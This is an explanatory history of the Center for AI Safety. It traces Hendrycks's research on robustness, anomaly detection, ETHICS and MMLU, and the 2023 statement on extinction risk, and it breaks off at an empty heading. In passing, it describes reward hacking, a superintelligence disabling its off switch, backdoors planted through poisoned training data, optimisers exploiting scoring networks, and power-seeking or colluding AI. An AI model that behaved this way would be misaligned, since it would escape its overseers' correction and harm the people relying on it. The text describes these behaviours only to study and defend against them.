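# The Center for AI Safety's move from machine-learning research to advocacy on catastrophic risk

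## What was machine-learning safety research before the Center for AI Safety?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the risks of artificial intelligence and campaigns to reduce them. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. It became widely known in 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A separate lobbying organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, works on legislation. CAIS is a different organisation from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

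Machine-learning researchers already knew Hendrycks for his collections of exam questions and damaged photographs, which are used to measure where AI models fail. Whether the centre later turned away from that work, or only became more vocal about what had always motivated it, depends in part on what the work was.

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program's behaviour comes from examples. Engineers choose a model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes them until the model's outputs on the examples score well. Nobody writes the resulting rules down, so they can't be read through for mistakes. A model may score well in training and then fail on slightly different inputs, and its makers may find out only afterwards. ML safety is research on making such systems reliable, easy to monitor and well directed, using the field's ordinary methods of datasets, experiments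 and scores.

### An agenda about accidents

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems that became a standard reference. They defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that arises from the poor design of a real AI system. In an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the finished system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. The definition excludes deliberate misuse but covers harm of any size, so a broken vase and a wrecked power grid could both qualify.

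They traced accidents to three sources. A designer may specify the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it too expensive to check often, or may have the right objective and still train the system on too little or badly chosen experience. From these they drew five research problems, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
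- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, though people can check its choices only now and then.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, the robot should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office become dangerous on a factory floor.

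The vase problem is fairly typical of the research. A designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot may still short out a socket or damage a wall, and no one can list every such harm in advance. A more general remedy subtracts points according to how far the room is from its starting state. But a robot trained this way is rewarded for preventing all change, including changes that other people are trying to make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That is better, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway across the room with a heavy box. Researchers could test these proposals immediately in small simulations, without a machine smarter than a person, and Amodei and colleagues had chosen the problems partly for that reason.

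*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long treatise on AI systems that act for their users, still explains accidents using the problems on the list and a household version of the same robot.

### Superintelligence on one side, discrimination on the other

An older line of thought had started by considering machines much more capable than people. According to the scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, which he expected to do enormous good. The institute then shifted from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its early years, it had close ties to transhumanism, the movement that hopes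 to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

The best-known statement of the worry is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A very capable system whose only goal was making paperclips could be dangerous without any hostility to people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who can switch the system off, so a system that pursued its goal competently enough would have reason to take the resources and disable the switch. Writers in this tradition reasoned about idealised agents that maximise some quantity. They ran few experiments because such machines did not exist.

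Amodei and colleagues distinguished their own work from this, writing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They listed Bostrom's and MIRI's work under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own, with little application to modern machine learning.

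The difference was more in method than in subject. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that reward hacking is a general form of a problem MIRI had already studied as wireheading, and they hoped their research would help against both short-term and long-term risks. They called small accidents a "very concrete threat" and considered the risk of larger ones harder to gauge, but they did not dismiss it. They also noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, so the phrase already covered both broken vases and human extinction. In their acknowledgements, they thanked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher of existential risk, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which would become the largest early funder of CAIS.

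Other researchers concentrated on harms that AI systems were already causing, such as discrimination in hiring, surveillance and loss of privacy. People often call them the AI ethics camp and contrast them with an AI safety camp that stresses accidents, loss of control and catastrophe. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru produced one of the ethics camp's best-known early findings, that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Fairness researchers also defined mathematical criteria for equal treatment and proved that several of them cannot, in general, be met at the same time. In 2016, at least, the two camps were not sharply divided. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems and wrote that research on them had "both urgency and great promise".

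### What Hendrycks built as a student

Four months after that agenda appeared, Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago worked on part of its fifth problem, distributional shift. A classifier usually assigns an unfamiliar input to one of its existing categories, often with high confidence, rather than flagging it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave the example of a medical model that confidently diagnoses difficult cases it should pass to a doctor. They cited the 2016 agenda as a reason the problem matters.

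Their method uses a number that the classifier already produces. A neural network that sorts images into n categories first computes a raw score z for each. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The detector uses only the highest softmax probability and flags an input when that probability is low. For example, if a classifier gives a photograph raw scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the softmax converts them to probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. A second photograph with scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 has a highest probability of only 51%. With a threshold of 70%, the detector accepts the classifier's answer for the first photograph and flags the second.

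The probability is a poor guide when taken at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it returned an average confidence of 91%. A network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes had an average confidence of 80% on the images it got wrong. The method is still useful because misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than correctly classified, familiar ones, even when both score high. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing. The colour-photograph network reached 95% when the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of scenes from another collection.

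The score fell where the difference was subtle. A program that labelled parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, reached only 61% when it had to tell newspaper text from weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the method as a baseline for others to beat. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the baseline still "nontrivial to surpass". Hendrycks co-wrote that survey, so he was not a neutral judge. Engineers elsewhere also kept using the method. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) includes the same threshold rule among the detectors it compares for spotting new kinds of fault.

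Detection tells an operator that something is wrong. Robustness is the complementary property: the model goes on working. Most research on it at the time concerned adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly and with great care in order to fool one particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, asked instead how classifiers cope with bad weather and cheap cameras. Their benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) is ImageNet-C. It starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition, and damages them in fifteen ways:

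- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test. Researchers are not supposed to train networks on these images, because the test is meant to show how networks handle damage absent from their training data.

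A raw error rate would mislead, since fog hides an object far more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network whose success in the ImageNet competition set off the boom in deep learning. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's error rates on one type of corruption at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

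CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over all fifteen types. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. Here is the calculation with invented error rates and only two types of corruption:

| Error rate (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog, new network | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
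| Fog, AlexNet | 44 | 52 | 60 | 68 | 76 | 300 |
| Noise, new network | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 300 |
| Noise, AlexNet | 65 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 95 | 400 |

The corruption error is 150/300, or 50%, for fog and 300/400, or 75%, for noise. The mean of the two is 62.5%.

A network can do well on foggy images simply because it does well on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second measure, relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before taking the ratio. Suppose the new network errs on 5% of clean images and AlexNet on 40%. Over five severities of fog, the new network's error rises by a total of 150 − 25 = 125 points and AlexNet's by 300 − 200 = 100, so the relative corruption error is 125%. Fog raises the new network's error more than AlexNet's, even though the new network makes half as many mistakes in fog.

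In Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results, ResNet-50, a much newer design than AlexNet, had an error of 23.9% on clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, a fall of about 45%. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7%, a fall of only 23%. They concluded that relative robustness had barely changed over those generations of networks. Progress in general capabilities had improved the scores on corrupted images, but reliability as such had not improved. The measurement is useful to safety researchers because it shows where ordinary progress will not solve the problem alone. Other groups soon took up the benchmark. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), for instance, reports both mCE and the plain average error, and notes that researchers had been preparing the images in slightly different ways.

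In 2020 Hendrycks moved to language. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that test whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgements. It has five parts:

- Justice: is a given reason for treating someone differently a reasonable one?
- Virtue ethics: which character trait does a person's behaviour show?
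- Deontology, the ethics of duties and rules: does an excuse release someone from a request? (Someone who has been asked to walk the dog might reply that it had a walk half an hour ago.)
- Utilitarianism: which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it?
- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

The best model of the time averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder version, where random guessing gave 24%. One model rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The test leaves out real dilemmas, and its writers all came from the United States, Canada and Britain, so it covers a narrow range of moral agreement. It also measures whether a model can predict a moral judgement, not whether it would act on one. Hendrycks and his co-authors offered the justice part as an alternative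 to mathematical definitions of fairness, which they thought too simple, so the dataset is fairly close to the concerns of the AI ethics camp. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same design, reuses its five categories.

A month later, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) published *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced the benchmark that made Hendrycks known well beyond safety research. The test, known as MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice papers for real examinations. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, scored 43.9%, crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and they estimated that experts would score 89.8%. Later models have passed the expert estimate.

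MMLU, the most influential thing Hendrycks built as a student, mainly measures general capabilities. It also has some connection to safety. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that models scored close to chance on subjects such as law and morality, and they found that GPT-3's confidence could differ from its accuracy by 24 percentage points. But raising a model's MMLU score made it more knowledgeable but not obviously safer, so it is hard to describe the early work as pure safety research.

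### Shared authors, and a new organisation

Some contributors to the 2016 agenda worked with Hendrycks from early on. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had moved to Berkeley by 2020 and co-wrote both ETHICS and MMLU. He and John Schulman of OpenAI, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, then joined Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues in writing a new agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It defined the field as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

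The work's funding also linked it to existential risk. The ETHICS acknowledgements, from two years before CAIS existed, record that Hendrycks held fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, and that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the dataset. That fund is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The movement's donors have financed much of the work on AI risk.

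One of the centre's first projects was a free online course. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022) described lectures on robustness, anomaly detection and models with hidden triggers, followed by a final part on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe (Dan H and Oliver Z are the forum names of Hendrycks and Zhang). They said they made a new course partly because most existing teaching material assumed a reader who was unusually open to the idea of existential risk, and they wanted to reach machine-learning researchers who were not.

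The same purpose appears in a hiring notice that Zhang posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, one of the earliest statements of the organisation's aims. The Center for AI Safety gave its mission there as to "promote safety and x-risk in the broader ML community", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. According to the notice, this meant that most machine-learning researchers should know the arguments for risks from AI, and many of them should work on the problem. The means to that end included empirical research, competitions, workshops, fellowships and summer programmes. So from its first year the centre was trying to persuade people as well as run experiments, though its audience was fellow researchers and not yet voters or legislators.

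The Center for AI Safety's early funders came largely from effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave it $6.5 million in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and Zhang, writing as Oliver Z, later confirmed that one planned competition had lost its funding as a result. GZERO Media reported the gift in 2023, when the bankrupt exchange's managers were considering whether they could recover the money.

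That same month Open Philanthropy awarded the centre $5,160,000. The grant page, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, describes the recipient as doing "technical research and field-building" to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. Another $1,433,000 paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Open Philanthropy made a second general grant of $4,025,729 in April 2023 and an exit grant of $1,866,559 that October, bringing the total for the four grants to about $12.5 million. A partner foundation's page for the April grant, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, describes the centre's work as "research, field-building, and advocacy". The word "advocacy" was new, and the centre published its statement on extinction the next month, though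 a line in a grant database is thin evidence about an organisation's plans.

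## Was catastrophic risk already the reason for the technical work?

Whether CAIS changed direction depends on the purpose of its founder's research. Hendrycks explained that purpose twice before the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2021, he and three co-authors wrote a research agenda for academics. In 2022, he discussed many of the same problems on forums whose readers already took the risk of extinction seriously, and gave different reasons for working on them.

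### The agenda for academics

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the field under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The first three match the terms of a rule of thumb from risk analysis, which Hendrycks later wrote out as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A wet floor is a hazard. A warning sign reduces people's exposure to it, and a young adult who slips is less vulnerable than an elderly person. Similarly, alignment keeps a system from creating hazards, monitoring reduces exposure to them, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Nobody has units for these three quantities, but treating risk as their product gives a reason to work on all of them at once, since halving each would cut the risk to an eighth. Systemic safety covers a model's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on and the judgement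 of the people in charge of it.

The agenda treated rare events as a robustness problem. A driverless car has to recognise stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or made of lights. It also has to ignore a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in the hand of a traffic officer. Each case is unusual, but there are many of them, and carmakers with petabytes of driving data had still not covered them all. The agenda proposed building tests around extreme and unfamiliar conditions, including ones that people find hard.

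The monitoring problems that Hendrycks and his co-authors listed include backdoors. For example, a face-recognition system that controls a building's door might work properly except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant such a trigger by slipping a few doctored images into training data that a company collects from the web. Ordinary testing won't find it, because the testers don't know which piece of jewellery to try. The group suggested contests in which some researchers hide backdoors and others look for them.

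The alignment section deals with goals that are hard to specify. Designers usually settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system that pursues the proxy hard enough may fail to achieve the real goal. In one boat-racing game, an AI player learned to score highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. This is close to the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an earlier list of problems that the 2021 agenda openly builds on.

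The oddest proposal under systemic safety is a forecasting tool for political leaders. Although nuclear weapons worked reliably throughout the Cold War, misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to disaster several times. A model that forecasts events might make rash decisions less likely. Researchers could test one by giving it only the information available before a historical crisis and asking it to predict what happened next.

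Most of this would not have surprised a reviewer at a machine-learning conference. The examples are car crashes, hackers and the stock-market plunge of May 2010, when automated traders briefly wiped out a trillion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues argued for starting early by citing a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about three quarters of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. As an example of competitive pressure, they cited Boeing, which cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with its rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people. They added that governments nearly always write safety rules after a disaster, too late to prevent the first one, and that lobbying may obstruct those rules. They called policy work integral to safe deployment but returned to technical problems because they expected technical readers.

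The appendix is blunter. It grades each problem from one to three for importance, and defines the grades as follows:

- one: progress reduces the risk of catastrophes
- two: progress directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes
- three: progress directly reduces the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes

A permanent catastrophe is roughly what other writers call an existential one. None of the grades are based on the ordinary benefits discussed in the main text, such as fewer crashes or better malware filters. A reader who reached the appendix in 2021 could therefore have worked out the basis for the ranking, though the phrase "existential risk" would have made it clearer.

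### The same problems for readers who feared extinction

The following year Hendrycks and a co-author, who posted as TW123, published a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people had discussed existential risk from AI for years. The series proposed that safety researchers adopt habits of mainstream machine learning such as measurable goals and peer review, avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and attend to institutions, incentives and safety culture as well as algorithms.

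Hendrycks had to convince academics that safety was a proper subject for research, and he also had to persuade readers on the forums that such research was relevant to the risk of extinction. Many of these readers thought that serious work on existential risk meant mathematical theory about hypothetical superintelligent agents, and that research on damaged photographs had little to do with it. One commenter objected that the series seemed to tell machine-learning researchers that they could make real progress on safety without changing what they did.

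In the fifth post, Hendrycks and TW123 described the 2021 agenda as a paper for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then went back over many of its problems, added some others, and explained how each related to existential risk.

Adversarial robustness shows how the reasons changed. The academic case is about security. A company may use a neural network to spot intruders or malware, and anyone who finds an input that fools the network gets past it. Most researchers had studied a simplified contest, in which the attacker adds a change δ to the n pixel values of an image and has to keep the change small:

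‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

With p = 2, the rule limits the ordinary geometric length of the change. As p grows towards infinity, it limits the largest change to any single pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on this simplification, since real attackers don't obey the rule. Someone trying to get a copyrighted image past a filter may rotate it, and malware doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as the detector misses it.

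In the existential version, the attacker is another AI. Suppose engineers train one network to score how good an outcome is by human standards, and set a second system to achieve the highest score it can. The scoring network will contain errors, and the second system will tend to find them because exploiting them is an easy way to raise its score. A terrible outcome that scores highly is like an altered photograph that a classifier confidently mislabels. Hendrycks and TW123 argued that a scoring network that nobody could fool in this way would be safe to optimise. They also defended the field's preoccupation with images, arguing that attacks on image classifiers give an early look at what a powerful optimiser would do because these attacks are unusually strong. An attacker can calculate which change to each pixel does the most damage.

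The 2021 agenda already contained this argument. Its section on alignment describes one network that maximises the score given by a second network and exploits the second network's mistakes, and it recommends adversarial robustness as the remedy. The section does not extend the argument to the end of the world, so an academic reader in 2021 could learn the mechanism from it but not how serious the authors thought the consequences could be.

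The fifth post lists objections to each area. The most damaging one to the existential case for adversarial robustness is that little knowledge had passed between research on images and research on text. If defences for images don't carry over to text, it is optimistic to expect them to carry over to a learned model of human values. The other objections are that existing defences made models noticeably less accurate, which gives companies a reason to leave them out, and that two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude instead of competing. The academic case doesn't depend on answering these objections, because people already try to evade malware detectors.

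The two cases for anomaly detection, the subject of Hendrycks's 2016 baseline, differ mainly in scale. In the case made to academics, the models were nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators have few accidents for such dangerous work. They rely on alarms, which have to be accurate because people who hear too many false ones stop responding. Detectors would also help catch people misusing AI, who have every incentive to try something new. In 2022 Hendrycks and TW123 hoped for a watchdog that would notice a rogue AI well before it became unstoppable, and for tripwires around systems that nobody yet considered safe. Detectors might also scan hospitals for engineered pathogens, or warn of a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it.

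They quoted the obvious objection in its most pessimistic form: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." This applies much more to a sudden takeover than to a slow one, and nobody in 2022 could show which was more likely. They answered that any serious safety effort includes some means of detecting failure. That is sound engineering and justifies including detectors, but it doesn't show whether they deserve the top grade for importance.

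The grades themselves allow a more direct comparison. Both texts rate problems for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on them) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring), on a scale from one to three. For six problems that appear in both in roughly the same form, the ratings moved as follows between 2021 and 2022:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
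| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Backdoors and hidden functions | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| AI that helps with moral philosophy | 2 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Forecasting for decision-makers | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 |

Fourteen of the eighteen ratings are identical, and the other four changed by one point. An author who had only recently started using existential risk as a criterion would probably have changed the ratings more. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Hendrycks contributed to both sets of ratings, but it fits the appendix's definition of importance.

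The list did change. The 2022 post has a full entry on power-averseness, research on AI systems that avoid gaining more power than a task requires. It gives the area the top rating for importance and neglectedness, and warns that power-seeking systems with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. In the 2021 agenda, power-seeking gets part of one sentence near the end of the alignment section. Cooperation between AI systems likewise went from a passing remark to a full entry. Hendrycks had given the least conventional topics little space in the agenda because it was written for an academic audience.

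In the fifth post, Hendrycks and TW123 also openly discuss the uses of research apart from its results. Their reasons for studying adversarial robustness include help with "safety community building efforts". They saw backdoor research as a chance to steer an existing field towards existential risk, and as a way for safety researchers to build careers. They called the idea of faithful outputs "a very easy sell to the ML community", and concluded that many of the problems suited outreach beyond the small group whose only motive was existential safety. So the technical work was partly a means of recruitment, at least by 2022.

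### Which research passes the test?

Importance, neglectedness and tractability are standard criteria for choosing causes in effective altruism. Hendrycks added the AI-specific condition that research presented as safety work shouldn't also make models more capable in general, because that would bring dangerous systems closer. He and his co-authors called such side effects capabilities externalities.

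The condition is harder to apply than it sounds, because more capable models often do better on safety measures too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among existing image classifiers each extra point of accuracy goes with an extra half point on a test of anomaly detection. One team publishes a method that raises accuracy by four points and detection by two. A second team leaves accuracy unchanged and raises detection by three. The first team's detection gain is just what the existing trend predicts from its accuracy gain, and its method speeds up progress the industry was already making. Only the second team's result counts as safety progress under this condition, because it improves detection beyond the trend. The posts call for researchers to show such progress by measurement instead of relying on their intentions. Hendrycks later helped apply similar reasoning to safety benchmarks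 in general, in a study of "safetywashing".

Hendrycks and TW123 used the test to take apart some familiar goals. Truthfulness, they argued, usually mixes three things: knowing more facts, stating the right degree of confidence, and asserting what one believes. The first is general capability, so they preferred to work on the other two. Even the choice of scoring rule can smuggle capability back in. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Lower is better. Take a model that says it is 60% sure of each answer and is right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence is exactly correct, and it scores

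0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

A second model that says 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores much better because it is more accurate. They advised safety researchers to use measures of calibration that don't also measure accuracy.

More awkwardly for the industry, they had doubts about training models on people's preferences between answers, which was how companies were making language models helpful. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them rewards it for being smarter. Hendrycks favoured teaching models about wellbeing, impartiality and other enduring values, also the subject of his own ETHICS dataset. The test was convenient for that work but much less convenient for MMLU, because under it safety researchers should leave general capability alone.

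In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika put the argument into an academic paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They discussed how to influence the safety of systems that don't exist yet, and how naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. They proposed improving the balance between safety and capabilities. A lab that makes its model both safer and much more powerful may leave the world in more danger, because the extra power increases the harm a failure can do. The appendices describe speculative hazards, match them with experiments researchers could run, and supply an "x-risk sheet", a form researchers can attach to a paper to explain how the work bears on existential risk and whether it might speed up AI in general.

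The sheet is meant to get machine-learning researchers to discuss extinction in their own publications, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* has the subject in its title. By the summer of 2022, almost a year before the statement that made CAIS famous, Hendrycks had dropped whatever reticence he had thought necessary for academics in 2021.

### A new aim, a new audience or a hidden one?

These texts count against the first of three readings of the centre's history, which is that Hendrycks and his colleagues began with an interest in reliable software and later came to fear catastrophe. If that were so, catastrophe should be missing from their early work, and their priorities should shift when it appears. The 2021 appendix and the nearly unchanged ratings don't fit this pattern. Funders concerned with existential risk were also already supporting Hendrycks in 2020, when ETHICS came out.

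Hendrycks dates the motive even earlier, to college, when he says an adviser persuaded him to go into AI to reduce existential risk. By his account, he chose this over a career in trading, where he would have given away his earnings. He said he spent a week on general capabilities to secure some freedom as a researcher, and then moved to work relevant to safety.

Hendrycks gave that account in 2022 to readers who admired such a motive. He could have exaggerated his fear of extinction for them, just as he may have toned it down in 2021 for academics, who preferred talk of stop signs. The account also oversimplifies, since MMLU took much longer than a week. Readers of the 2016 paper on anomaly detection cannot tell whether fear of extinction or a wish for better medical software motivated it. Documents support the claim that catastrophic risk was the reason for the work from 2021 onwards, but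 for the years before 2020 the evidence is mostly Hendrycks's word.

The second reading is that the aim stayed the same and the audience changed. If so, the problems should stay the same while the reasons given for them vary with the audience, and the two texts largely fit that pattern. This reading also fits a remark in the fifth post's conclusion that the wider machine-learning community could work on many of these problems without sharing the authors' concern about extinction. For example, someone might study backdoors to stop human attackers, and the results would be just as useful to someone worried about a deceptive superintelligence.

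On the third reading, Hendrycks concealed an aim and later admitted it. The strongest evidence for this is the line about an unreceptive audience, where he described leaving out a reason because readers would have reacted badly to it. The tone also differed. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" research on fairness, privacy and ethics. In the forum series, Hendrycks and TW123 described AI ethics as a field dominated by fairness, bias and inequality that often adopts "anti-normative positions". The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, but the second is less favorable to fairness research.

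Concealment, though, should involve some effort to keep the secret. Hendrycks put his name to the posts on public websites, and *Pragmatic AI Safety* also had its own web address. He explained there why the 2021 paper had said less. Few conference reviewers would have looked for an explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, and people who read the paper in 2021 couldn't have found one there, because the posts did not yet exist. But the paper's own appendix had ranked problems by their bearing on permanent catastrophe from the start.

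The academic reasons were true and sufficient by themselves, so a reader who took up backdoor research because of the jewellery example was not misled into useless work. But the omission would have made it harder for that reader to judge why these problems were on the list and others were not, and the reader might reasonably have wanted to know that the lead author had extinction in mind. His co-authors may not have shared that motive. Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote the 2021 paper but not the 2022 post, so the remark about the paper's audience is Hendrycks's description of a joint work.

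The second reading fits best, with a little of the third in it. Hendrycks chose his arguments to suit his readers, as most people do, and in 2021 he held back the one he probably cared about most. The first reading is wrong about his aims, at least from 2021, but partly right about his methods. Hendrycks has said that he wants more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. That is very ambitious for a field in which, by his own count in 2022, a "handful" of people worked on some of the problems he ranked highest. But the goal was still to change what researchers work on, through benchmarks, courses and prizes. The agenda and the posts give many reasons for governments to act, but contain no plan for a public campaign or a bill.

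## What did the 2023 Statement on AI Risk say, and how was it received?

CAIS's public campaign began on 30 May 2023 with a one-sentence statement of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hendrycks had tailored his earlier arguments to each audience, but CAIS used the same sentence for everyone. More than 350 people had signed it by the end of the first day, including the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

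### One sentence and no demands

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the statement's form. He had worried about superintelligent AI since 2012, when he took Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures. He went to study under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal hoping to hear good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody had thought about the issue. Krueger later told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. He attributed his colleagues' lack of concern mainly to culture and history in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), which *New Scientist* published a month before the statement.

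In the introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), CAIS similarly said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to "open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, knows that the others know this, and so on. Ten professors who worry privately, each believing that the other nine do not, will probably all keep quiet. A public list of names can end the silence without changing anyone's opinion of the risks. Hendrycks described the statement similarly to the *New York Times*, calling it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

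The statement was short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message. A long list also gives every expert something to object to. People could sign the single sentence whether they feared engineered viruses or a machine that escapes human control, and whether they favoured licences, a treaty or more research. The organisers first showed it to a few well-known scientists, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed it.

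Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter that asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the two appeals. More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed the letter, but few worked at the leading labs. Employees who signed it were asking their own company to stop work, while the CAIS statement contained no specific demand.

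The absence of demands also helped attract people who wanted more drastic action. Worley (2023), in *Statement on AI Risk*, welcomed the sentence as a narrow way to build consensus and noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had signed it after declining to sign the pause letter. Yudkowsky thought the letter's proposed six-month pause was far too short. The statement's signatories therefore included both Sam Altman, who was building the most famous AI models in the world, and Yudkowsky, who wanted him to stop but agreed with him on how much the problem mattered.

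### The people on the list

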